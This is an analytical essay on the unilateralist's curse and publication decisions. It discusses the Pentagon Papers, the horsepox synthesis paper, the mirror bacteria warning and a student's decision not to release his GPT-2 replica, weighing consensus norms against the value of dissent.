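But Ellsberg would still have had to imagine how other people would vote. Someone who is sure that the public needs to see certain documents will probably also be sure that the public would agree after seeing them. The wider vote would correct his judgement only if he had evidence of what other people thought, or if somebody else chose the voters and asked them. Warren's mediation panel would have come close to this, since both sides would have nominated members and the judge would have chosen among them.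 Ellsberg had no obvious equivalent, because anyone he consulted about the papers would have needed clearance, which only the government could give.

### The historical record

Ellsberg's case is part of a larger problem with the principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose. They admit that if they "backtest" it on history, it is not at all clear that following it would have had "a net positive effect". Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them.

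"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes examples both for and against seeking agreement. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, and only one of them had to do so for the damage to occur.

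In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He at first vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. He had made the kind of error that the model describes, but it is still unclear whether his disclosure did more harm than good.

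One of Bostrom and colleagues' two defences is that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This is a good reason not to judge unilateral action by a list of famous dissidents. But it doesn't show that the failures outweigh the successes, because a few enormous successes can be worth more than many small failures. Memory is also biased in the opposite direction, since a good idea that somebody kept secret usually leaves no record.

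The other defence is that the curse may have done some good by accident. If scholars in past centuries were far too deferential to authority, the extra unilateral action that the curse produces would have brought them closer to the right amount. The curse would still have been an error, but it would have offset their deference.

This defence creates a problem for the remedy, because people who are already cautious may overcorrect. Suppose that custom and fear already make each of five scientists keep quiet unless she estimates the value of publishing at more than 1.13, the threshold that best corrects the curse for five people. The group then releases a harmful result 8.0% of the time and suppresses a good one 5.1% of the time, although none of its members has heard of the curse. If they now learn about it and each raise their threshold by another 1.13, harmful releases fall to 0.3%, but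 the group suppresses good results 58% of the time. A majority vote would not help if each scientist still voted to publish only when her estimate exceeded 1.13, since the group would then suppress good results 60% of the time.

Anyone applying the principle therefore has to know how deferential the group already is. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the principle is right where the bias from the curse is larger than any bias against acting alone. They suggest that this has become true of science since the Enlightenment, because science now rewards originality and being first. That seems plausible for a researcher who hopes to publish before a rival, but much less plausible for an official who would risk prison by leaking a document.

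### What changed between 2013 and 2016

The working paper discusses these difficulties at greater length. In a note on the embarrassing case of Galileo, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he may not have been in a unilateralist situation, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. The 2016 article omits Galileo but still mentions the Church's influence on thought before the Enlightenment.

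It also drops an argument from luck. A gambler can be irrationally confident about a roll of the dice and still win. Ignoring the principle might likewise have been a mistake that happened to turn out well. One objection is that such luck is unlikely to last for many centuries. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the bets may have been correlated. If thousands of people were in effect all betting that science and innovation would go well, history may contain only one large bet, and winning it is not very surprising.

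This answer defends the principle against the historical record, but if history is a single bet, the record is nearly worthless as evidence and cannot show that the principle would have helped, either. The working paper explains that this argument and the argument about deference have different practical consequences. If past dissidents were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference persists, removing the curse alone could make things worse. The working paper compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. It suggests trying to remove both biases together, which would mean encouraging people to disagree more openly but act alone less often.

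The largest change is that the 2016 article omits the working paper's section on the danger of strengthening groups that are already powerful. Ellsberg appears in that section alongside the mafia bosses, while the 2016 article discusses him under the question of whether unilateral action has been good for humanity.

Ellsberg's case raises the question of who benefits when insiders defer to one another. Extending the vote to more people may show that he was right to leak the papers, but officials can still use the same principle to keep each other quiet by insisting that only people with clearance are fit to vote. The 2016 article makes this slightly easier for them. The working paper had considered extending the vote to everyone affected, and the article adds the option of extending it to everyone competent to judge. But the article also adds a warning that deferring to existing institutions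 may mean deferring to biased ones.

### Armstrong's reply

Bostrom and colleagues worried that the curse had been offsetting excessive deference, but Armstrong thought that institutions were already counteracting the curse. In his 2016 reply, he considers a city that could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere. In theory, the most optimistic city in the world would decide for everyone, but he finds it very unlikely that a city would start while the rest of the world objected. Countries would negotiate at tedious length until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly agreed, sharing information and comparing their estimates along the way.

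He connects this with Edmund Burke's view that traditions and institutions contain collective wisdom about how to restrain dangerous tendencies. Armstrong thinks it is enough to make the weaker claim that institutions adapt to problems that have occurred before, so individuals don't all have to reason perfectly. Some institutions make use of people's errors. Most new businesses pursue ideas that the majority considers worthless, and the majority is usually right, but society gains from having many people try. Courts, politics and universities also get useful results from people who argue for their own side.

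The comparison with business only partly applies to disclosure. An entrepreneur who is too optimistic mostly loses her own and her investors' money, while a person who publishes a dangerous method imposes the loss on strangers. Armstrong's argument is also less reassuring when the institution is at fault. Ellsberg believed the public needed to know what its government had done in Vietnam, and the secrecy system was working as intended when it kept the papers hidden.

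The first of the three areas where Armstrong expected institutions to fail is tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work with internal reviews, reviews by researchers with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These are the usual safeguards for ordinary research, and Armstrong saw no reason to think they could handle a risk this large. Because such disasters are rare, estimates of them also depend heavily on theoretical models, so they vary more from person to person, which makes the curse worse.

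In poorly regulated areas, nobody catches a designer's mistake. Armstrong's example is leaded petrol, which did enormous harm partly because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution. New technologies pose a related problem because regulation usually comes after them. He thought large technology companies should take the curse more seriously than small ones, since a large company can release a product to so many people at once that governments may be unable to withdraw it later. He concluded that the company should not rely on its first judgement, but not that it should abandon the product. He placed artificial intelligence in all three areas, but he meant future systems and explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

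Armstrong's criteria separate the two disclosures fairly well. The hydrogen bomb article carried a small chance of extreme harm, and although the law covered it, the courts could not keep the information secret for long. The Pentagon Papers described past decisions, in a field the government already regulated heavily. Armstrong did not discuss either case, but by his reasoning the editors of *The Progressive* had much more reason to worry about the curse than Ellsberg did.

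### "Mostly good"

In the LessWrong post *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) goes further than Armstrong. He observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. He starts from the admission about history and adds more people who did good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who told his fellow doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis.

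Hornbein argues that the pressures that held such people back still exist. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their group and fear punishment, which today is often the loss of funding or promotion. Improvements are also hard to find, and he thinks applying the principle of conformity to everything would slow progress further. He makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but thinks that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm rather than to the curse.

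His list has the weakness that Bostrom and colleagues warned about, since he found the names in what he calls a cursory glance through history. Several of them also don't fit the model, which assumes people who share the same aims but estimate the consequences differently. Tubman and Schindler were opposing slaveholders and Nazis, who did not share their aims. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live.

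The *Progressive* case is a counterexample to Hornbein's claim about weapons. The magazine's editors were private citizens who believed they were serving the public, and they published information about the most destructive weapon in existence. Everyone involved knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, but they disagreed about how much this article would add to the danger, and an argument about specific harms had already failed to settle that. Still, Hornbein's advice would have improved the discussion. Officials had offered to identify the passages that worried them, which gave the editors something definite to consider, whereas a general appeal to the curse would not have helped them decide what to cut.

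A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives another argument against trusting a majority. The commenter imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. A simple count would make the guru's view the consensus even if his followers merely repeat it. In that case, at the error rate used earlier and starting from even odds, three dissenters who independently reached the same conclusion would outweigh the guru by 28 to 1, however many followers he had.

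The commenter's advice is to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views and then combine them before taking an important action. The 2016 article's slogan similarly recommends complying in action while defying in thought, but the commenter puts more weight on the defiance because a group learns little from members who have copied one another. Thinking and acting are harder to separate when information is dangerous, because people usually test their views by talking about them.

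Another commenter accepts that acting alone has mostly been good but thinks this could change suddenly, because technology is entering a different phase. Someone replies that people in every age could have made the same claim. The first commenter answers that the inventor of the machine gun changed only the timing of events, since somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could either end human history or carry humanity past its present dangers. Past experience would then be a poor guide, for much the same reason that Armstrong gives in his discussion of tail risks. But this argument applies only to a disclosure that could have such an effect, which somebody would have to show, so it gives no reason to keep a document like the Pentagon Papers secret.

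Another comment questions whether the famous cases belong in the argument. The argument assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and the commenter doubts that this was true of the Church in Galileo's time, or of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret, many of whom had taken part in what the papers revealed. If the commenter is right, these cases are not evidence that the principle fails in the situations it was designed for. They do show how easily someone could apply it in the wrong situation, since officials who are protecting themselves can also claim to be protecting the public. The commenter thinks the argument is stronger within effective altruism, because similar ideas about the common good drew most of its members together.

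## Two publication decisions in biology: horsepox and mirror bacteria

Biologists who study dangerous viruses mostly share the aim of preventing disease. Their disputes about publishing therefore fit the model better than Ellsberg's dispute with officials who had their own records to protect. Scientists handled publication very differently in two recent cases. A small team recreated an extinct virus and published the work despite objections from biosecurity experts, who try to prevent the misuse of biology. Almost seven years later, 38 scientists jointly published a warning about an organism that nobody can yet make.

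### How the horsepox paper came out

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, synthesised the horsepox virus. The pharmaceutical company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill and has probably died out in nature. But it is a close relative of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and somebody could recreate variola the same way. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it, and the only known stocks of variola are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, warns that a new outbreak could become a global catastrophe, because almost nobody is immunised now and governments hold limited vaccine reserves.

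Evans sat on the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees research on the remaining smallpox stocks. At its annual meeting in November 2016, in a late addition to the agenda, he told the other members that he had made horsepox. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), the news stunned Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending for the first time, who called it "a unilateral act". *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, that the journal *Science* brought the story to wider attention in July, and that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

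*PLOS One* had first sent the paper to a committee that screens research for possible misuse. The chair, Grant McFadden, is a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well and sat on the same WHO committee. He and about six others discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, without consulting outside security experts, and unanimously supported publication. According to the publisher's explanation, reproduced in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the committee thought the paper relied on known methods and gave no new information specific to making smallpox, and that the possible improvements in vaccines outweighed the risks.

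Several outsiders wrote to the journal to oppose publication, including Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Another letter asked whether the editors could hold back some details to allow time for a wider discussion. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist on the committee, told NPR that he saw the letters only a few days before publication and that he didn't think they would have changed his opinion.

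The critics disputed the committee's view of both the risks and the benefits. Pandora Report argues that the team had overcome obstacles that did not arise with the smaller viruses scientists had made before. It also points out that Evans himself had told the WHO his work was a stark demonstration that the same could be done with variola. On the benefits, Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* finds a weak scientific case for a horsepox vaccine and an even weaker business case. The United States already stockpiled a newer vaccine without the heart problems that an older one had caused, and in 2017 it agreed to spend up to $532 million on more.

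Some specialists were less alarmed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. An article in Nautilus argued that there were compelling reasons for horsepox research, since a vaccine based on it might have fewer side effects. Evans was unsure whether horsepox would make a better vaccine, and told NPR that he could argue either side.

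### Whether it was a case of the curse

A month after the paper appeared, the biotechnology researcher Gregory Lewis raised this question in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He imagines 100 scientists who each decide, impartially and in good faith, whether making horsepox would be good for humankind. Horsepox goes unmade only if all 100 decide against making it. If each scientist has only a 0.7% chance of mistakenly going ahead, there is still an even chance that at least one will.

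Other writers took up the horsepox example. UnHerd (2020) used it to show that the airborne HIV story was not far-fetched. The EA Forum post *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* describes dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, as particularly susceptible to the curse.

Lewis's 100 scientists are deciding whether to make the virus, which is a separate decision from whether to publish. A laboratory needed skill, money and a reason to make it. Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the necessary training and facilities are not widely accessible, so the real number may have been well below 100. Still, there were probably other such laboratories. CUSJC's *“Do-it-yourself” Smallpox study renews debate on ethical concerns in scientific research* reports that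 McFadden reacted to the news at the WHO meeting by wondering "what took the field so long".

The reasons other laboratories had not made horsepox matter more than the number of those laboratories. If ten capable laboratories had considered the project and rejected it as too dangerous, Evans was the outlier that the model describes. If they had no funding or no use for the virus, their inaction is no evidence of how dangerous the project was. Nobody kept a list of laboratories that considered making horsepox and decided against it, so it is hard to tell how closely Lewis's example matches what happened.

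The decision to publish involved different people. Only Evans, Noyce and their sponsor had the result, so no rival laboratory could have released it if they had stayed silent. But they could offer the paper to one journal after another. Inglesby observes that several journals may reject a dangerous paper, but "it only requires one willing publication" for it to appear. If each journal wrongly accepts a harmful paper 15.9% of the time, the error rate used earlier, the paper has a 40% chance of being published if offered to up to three journals and an 82% chance if offered to up to ten.

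The third journal could have learned from the decisions of the first two. If both had refused the paper as too dangerous, and the committee's approval counted as one opinion, then starting from even odds, the odds would be 5.3 to 1 that publication was harmful rather than good. But NPR reports only that at least one of them noted biosecurity concerns. If only one refused on those grounds, its refusal would just cancel out the committee's approval.

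Journals had already tried to deal with this problem in 2003, when they agreed to screen papers and seek outside advice about risky ones. The agreement, which Bostrom and colleagues cite as a possible remedy for the curse, followed papers on a modified mousepox virus and on the synthesis of poliovirus. But if each journal screens by its own judgement, the most permissive one still determines what gets published, as with national laws. A shared standard, or a habit of telling one another about refusals, would do more to prevent this.

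The *PLOS One* committee provided the kind of screening described in the 2003 statement, and Atlas, the first-listed author of that statement, was a member. Its decision also satisfied a unanimity rule. If seven members had judged the paper independently, each with an error rate of 15.9%, their agreement would have put the odds that publication was good at more than 100,000 to 1. That figure is not credible, because the members discussed the paper with each other, and McFadden's remark that everyone in the poxvirus community "pretty much knows everyone else" suggests that they had learned to think about such work in similar ways.

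The disagreement over horsepox was between professions more than between one optimist and a doubtful majority. Virologists tended to see a modest technical advance, while biosecurity experts tended to see a path to smallpox, though there were exceptions on both sides. Errors that follow professional lines are not independent, and a vote among virologists might well have had the opposite result from a vote among biosecurity experts. Arturo Casadevall, who edits another microbiology journal, told NPR that knowing the science doesn't qualify an editor to judge how others might misuse it. He wanted a national board that editors could ask for advice.

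Tonix's financial incentive is another reason to hesitate before calling this a case of the curse. A company that wins approval for a vaccine against a security threat can receive a government voucher and sell it for up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Tonix mentioned this possibility in a press release about horsepox. Evans worked as a consultant for the company but said he would not personally gain from sales of the vaccine. The scientists in Lewis's example are impartial, and the remedies in the 2016 article are meant for such people. A company with a product to sell may need a rule or a regulator, because it has a financial reason to go ahead even if it doesn't overestimate the benefit to the world.

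Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar, drew broader conclusions from Lewis's example. American rules on dual-use research did not apply to the experiment, because horsepox was not on the list of covered viruses and the funding was private. Even where the rules applied, they left most decisions to individual researchers, so the most extreme outlier could decide for everyone. She called for collective and open decisions, which the model supports. But she also described the curse as "a set of incentives", although it would remain even if every scientist had perfect incentives. And she proposed that scientists, funders and publishers should have to prove there is no danger before going ahead. Hardly any research on viruses could pass such a test, and anyone who remained unconvinced could block it, which would be a spoiler case. The argument from the curse supports this no more than it supports letting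 Evans decide alone.

### What earlier consultation could have changed

The strongest evidence that Evans should have consulted more widely concerns the availability of natural horsepox and has little to do with voting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a sample collected from Mongolian horses in 1976, although the official reason for synthesising the virus was that nobody could get the natural one. Evans had found the sample in 2014, and the CDC told him how to request it. He worried that forgotten restrictions on it might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine, and he did not pursue it.

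Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he had not known the sample might be available, and that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. Evans said the confusion was "probably my fault". If Lederman is right, a conversation between the two partners could have prevented the experiment without any vote or veto. It would not have revealed a dangerous secret, since asking whether a freezer contains horsepox does not help anyone make smallpox. Lederman later saw commercial advantages in the synthetic virus, so he might have chosen it anyway.

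Noyce and Evans replied to their critics in October 2018. They had told the WHO about their research interests, obtained every approval their university required, and commissioned a legal review. They also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper, and said the agencies' advice guided the final version. This is much more consultation than Endy's phrase suggests.

Inglesby objects that Evans never sought the WHO committee's approval and told it about the work only when it was complete. Evans pointed to a form he had filled in for a different WHO group in 2015, where he disclosed that he was discussing a possible contract with a company interested in making a poxvirus. "They knew I was doing this," he told NPR. Both accounts can be true, because Evans could declare an interest without asking for anyone's opinion. He also told the WHO that the authorities who handled his project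 may not have fully appreciated its significance. People who don't know what is at stake can approve a project without independently judging whether it is wise.

Noyce and Evans defended publication by arguing that talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint. Lederman said that Tonix could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing, and that a patent application would have made everything public anyway. Inglesby thought the team could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they made it. As with the hydrogen bomb article, publishing with some details held back was also an option, and the letter to the journal had asked for this.

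Noyce and Evans also claimed that attempts to oppose technological advances have failed for centuries, and that governments should regulate the products instead. They cited genetic engineering as a technology that people once feared and now benefit from. But genetic engineering began with a pause, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research that Bostrom and colleagues also use as an example. The microbiologists who agreed to it did not try to prevent the technology, and the delay lasted only months. Some of Evans's critics might have accepted a similar pause before publication, but others thought the work should never appear in full.

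Some proposals would reduce the danger no matter who publishes. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) suggests that funders could cover the up-front costs of a system for screening DNA orders, while journals, professional societies, companies and universities could help enforce a boycott of suppliers that sell unscreened DNA. A 50% government subsidy, costing about $500 million a year, would make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened. If dangerous papers are harder to act on, a mistaken decision to publish does less damage, even when nobody can agree on who should decide.

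The controversy does not seem to have changed what people expected of Tonix. In January 2020 the company announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz noted in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) that hardly anyone reacted.

### Deciding before the result exists

Nine months after his article on horsepox, Lewis and four colleagues published a longer study, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018). One of the four was Anders Sandberg, who was also one of the three philosophers who introduced the curse. Lewis and his coauthors mention horsepox as a recent sign that existing arrangements sometimes fail, but they never name the curse or tell scientists to get their colleagues' agreement before publishing. They recommend that scientists and institutions predict which projects will produce dangerous information,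 consider how much it would help good and bad actors, and release it in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

The advice to predict comes from experience with late decisions. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, described at a conference how his laboratory had made bird flu contagious between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing his paper only after he had submitted it. A second team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment, so silencing Fouchier alone would have achieved little. Attackers can also learn which result to look for from a public argument about whether to suppress it. Lewis and colleagues therefore prefer to have the argument before anyone does the work. Inglesby also thinks review should happen before an experiment begins or receives funding.

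Early review also avoids the risk that people consulted about an information hazard will leak the dangerous details, because nobody has those details yet. The idea for an experiment can still be hazardous, but usually less so than the finished method.

Lewis and colleagues also describe a case in which withholding information did harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also reduced the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. By limiting who could check the result, the original team had prolonged a false alarm. Scientists who withhold information to avoid the unilateralist's curse can do the same kind of harm, because they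 prevent colleagues from correcting their mistakes.

The study's account of attackers helps explain the horsepox dispute. If the only plausible attackers are few and highly skilled, publishing an easy discovery gives them little, since they could make it themselves. If there are many less capable attackers, the same discovery can supply a step that most of them could not have managed alone. Noyce and Evans had highly skilled attackers in mind when they said that talented scientists need no blueprint. Their reply is weaker for groups that have some skill but lack one or two steps. Intelligence analysts are better placed than virologists to estimate how many such groups exist, which is a reason to consult them.

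### The mirror bacteria warning

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, by two of the 38, explains that such bacteria might resist many of the body's immune defences, and that scientists might be able to build them within 10 to 30 years. The New York Times (2024) reported that the scientists feared an unstoppable pandemic, ruined crops or the collapse of ecosystems, and called for a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism. A 299-page technical report set out the reasoning.

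The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. More importantly, some members had spent years working toward the technology they were now warning against. They had reason to hope it was safe, so their agreement that it was not is stronger evidence than the same opinion from a habitual critic of biotechnology. The favourable opinions on horsepox, by contrast, came mostly from people who made or worked with such viruses. The author list on JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* also includes Endy, Inglesby and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tried to stop the horsepox paper. JCVI, the research institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, states that neither it nor its staff received any funding for the work.

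A long list of signatures is imperfect evidence, however, because it leaves out any scientists who read a draft and declined to sign. Thirty-eight signatures from forty invitations would be much stronger evidence than thirty-eight from two hundred. The signatories also worked from a common analysis, so they could share a mistake, as the *PLOS One* committee could. Their varied backgrounds make this less likely but don't rule it out.

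The warning about mirror bacteria was itself a disclosure that could do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe how American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. Similarly, a public statement that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic might interest somebody who had never heard of them. Anyone who had the worry could have posted it online without anyone else's agreement, so this too was a unilateralist situation.

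The decision to publish the warning about mirror bacteria was easier to defend than the horsepox decision. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a piece of information is less dangerous when many other necessary pieces are missing, and a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away. An attacker who read the warning in 2024 could do almost nothing with it, while funders and governments could still decide what research to allow. There was also time to consult, since a year of private discussion would have taken up at most a tenth of the lead time. An early disclosure by one of the 38 would have done little harm, because the group meant to publish eventually.

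Publication was also a way to counter another instance of the curse, in the decision whether to build mirror bacteria. If twenty laboratories could one day build them, and each relied on its own estimate of the danger, the most optimistic would decide for the world. If building them had a true value of −1 and the laboratories made the usual errors, at least one would go ahead 96.8% of the time. If fifteen of the twenty, chosen at random, promised not to, the figure would fall to 57.8%. If the fifteen most worried made the promise, it wouldn't fall at all, because the most optimistic laboratory would still be free to act. A pledge by people who were never going to build the organism therefore achieves little by itself.

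The warning therefore had to change the optimists' minds or persuade governments to restrain them. A detailed public report can change minds by giving every laboratory the same evidence, and a ban could restrain those laboratories. A private agreement among the 38 would have neither persuaded the optimists nor restrained them. The 2016 article's first remedy is to share information. For a small chance of an enormous loss, which Armstrong thought existing institutions handle badly, that may require people to publish the danger.

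If the 38 are wrong about the danger, a ban on mirror bacteria would prevent whatever good the research could have done. The former enthusiasts in the group were well placed to judge this loss, because they would bear some of it themselves. The 1974 moratorium carried less of this risk because it ended in a conference where scientists could decide to resume their work. A ban would need a similar review, or an early overestimate of the danger could keep it in place indefinitely.

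### Who chose the group

In both cases, the people who wanted to publish had a large say in who would judge whether they should. Evans chose which agencies to ask and which journals to try, though not the members of the *PLOS One* committee. The 38 became a group by agreeing to write together. The general public, who would suffer from a smallpox outbreak or a mirror pandemic, had no vote, and neither did most other biologists.

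Objectors had little power to stop either publication. The people who wrote to *PLOS One* could only try to persuade its editors, and when a journal rejected the horsepox paper, the researchers submitted it to another. A scientist who disagreed with the mirror bacteria warning could refuse to sign it and publish a reply. This might have weakened the warning, especially if several leading specialists had refused, but the others could still have published it. A minority's doubts could therefore reduce the warning's weight without any one scientist being able to silence the others.

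The same arrangement would have worked less well for horsepox. The paper's effect on the danger from smallpox depended on its contents, not on how many respected people had endorsed it, so refusing to sign would not have reduced that danger. The objectors needed a say before the experiment or a way to get the most sensitive details removed.

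## The student who copied GPT-2 and decided not to release it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had made a copy of a language model that the AI company OpenAI was keeping private. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. This gave potential objectors more than three weeks to respond, while people who opposed the horsepox paper had little chance to influence it before it appeared.

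### OpenAI's experiment

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write new text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose on many subjects, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. On 14 February it therefore published only a research paper, some code and a much smaller version with 117 million parameters.

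OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It wanted AI researchers to start discussing when to hold work back, as biologists and computer security experts already did. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes an OpenAI employee who described the decision as partly symbolic. The employee thought the field should change its habits while the danger still seemed like a joke, so that it would be ready when the danger was real.

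The company also knew that other groups could reproduce GPT-2 and hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used them. It released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two largest versions to selected partners for research on misuse and detection.

Many AI researchers disliked this. On some standard tests GPT-2 was only slightly better than earlier models, and Shevlane found that researchers tended to take a claim that it was dangerous as a claim to scientific credit. Some complained that journalists had tried the full model before other scientists could.

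### A copy and a deadline

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the copy had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 in cloud costs. A Google programme for researchers provided the rest of the computing for free, which he later valued at about $43,000. He had never worked with this type of model or with Google's chips before. He almost gave up because his hardware was too small, but when he mentioned this to the Google team, they gave him access to a much larger system.

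The student told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also distrusted authority and thought of himself as a hacker, and the secrecy around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive to him.

Leahy could consult people more easily than the scientists in the HIV story could. GPT-2 was already public knowledge, so he could describe his plan publicly without releasing the model. His invitation also had a deadline, which a norm of seeking agreement before disclosure usually lacks, and it gave nobody a veto, because an objection counted only if it convinced him. But he had already published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version, so people could object only to the release of the full model.

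### The argument that persuaded him

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, referring to Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy told Shevlane that this made him take the harms more seriously, but he still intended to release the model.

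He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI studies how to build superintelligent AI safely and had begun to keep its own research private by default. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he was worried about much more powerful systems that somebody might build later. The developers of such a system would need time to check that it was safe, and they would be less willing to take that time if they expected a rival to publish a copy and the rest of the field to mock them for waiting. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make caution normal, and if Leahy undermined it, the next developer would have less reason to try.

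This changed Leahy's mind immediately. He thought there was a small chance people would remember GPT-2 as the case that set the field's norms, and he didn't want to be the first person to break one. "The default norm is still: publish everything or we will make fun of you," he told Shevlane, adding that he had been part of the problem. Six days after his announcement, he published another essay explaining that he would keep the model to himself.

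Shlegeris's argument differs from the argument from the curse. He urged Leahy to consider an additional harm of releasing the model, the damage to a norm that might matter later. This argument would apply even if Leahy had been the only person who could copy GPT-2, whereas the curse gets worse as more people become able to act. Leahy also didn't need to doubt his own estimate of the danger to accept the argument, since Shlegeris largely shared that estimate.

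Leahy's second essay asked researchers to respect one another's safety concerns even when those concerns turn out to be wrong. But if every developer waits whenever one of them is worried, any one of them can hold up a release, which is a spoiler case. Waiting does much less harm if it lasts a few months than if it lasts until the worried developer is satisfied. With GPT-2 the harm was fairly small, because OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again after six months and kept releasing larger versions.

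### Whether he escaped the curse

A LessWrong post about the episode praised Leahy for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. Leahy had been ready to overturn OpenAI's decision alone, but he first explained his reasons at length and listened to the replies. He doesn't seem to have thought of it in those terms, since neither *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* nor *Addendum*, a short post in which he later assessed his copy, mentions the curse.

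The praise is partly deserved. Sharing information is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and Leahy did it more thoroughly than most people would. But in their model, discussion helps by correcting an estimate of the value of release that is too optimistic, and the main factual correction Leahy received made release look less risky. With OpenAI's help, he learned that his copy was far worse than GPT-2. On a test of predicting text from Wikipedia, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy 43.79. On another test the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. Leahy's own measurements were unreliable because he had let some of his test data get into the training data.

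In *Addendum* he concluded that the copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had published in February. Releasing it would therefore have done almost no direct harm, although he thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to training a better one. He had overestimated how much good or harm the release would do.

A majority vote might also have favoured release, since Leahy wrote that perhaps a majority of the people who responded to him fully supported it. But the respondents were whoever read his essay and chose to reply, including cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy. Most of them had probably never considered training such a model, so they were neither the people able to release one nor a fair sample of those a release would affect.

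The groups that could act might have voted differently depending on the question they were asked. The Israeli company AI21 trained a similar model and thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. It might have voted that GPT-2 was safe to publish and also that nobody should publish it before OpenAI did.

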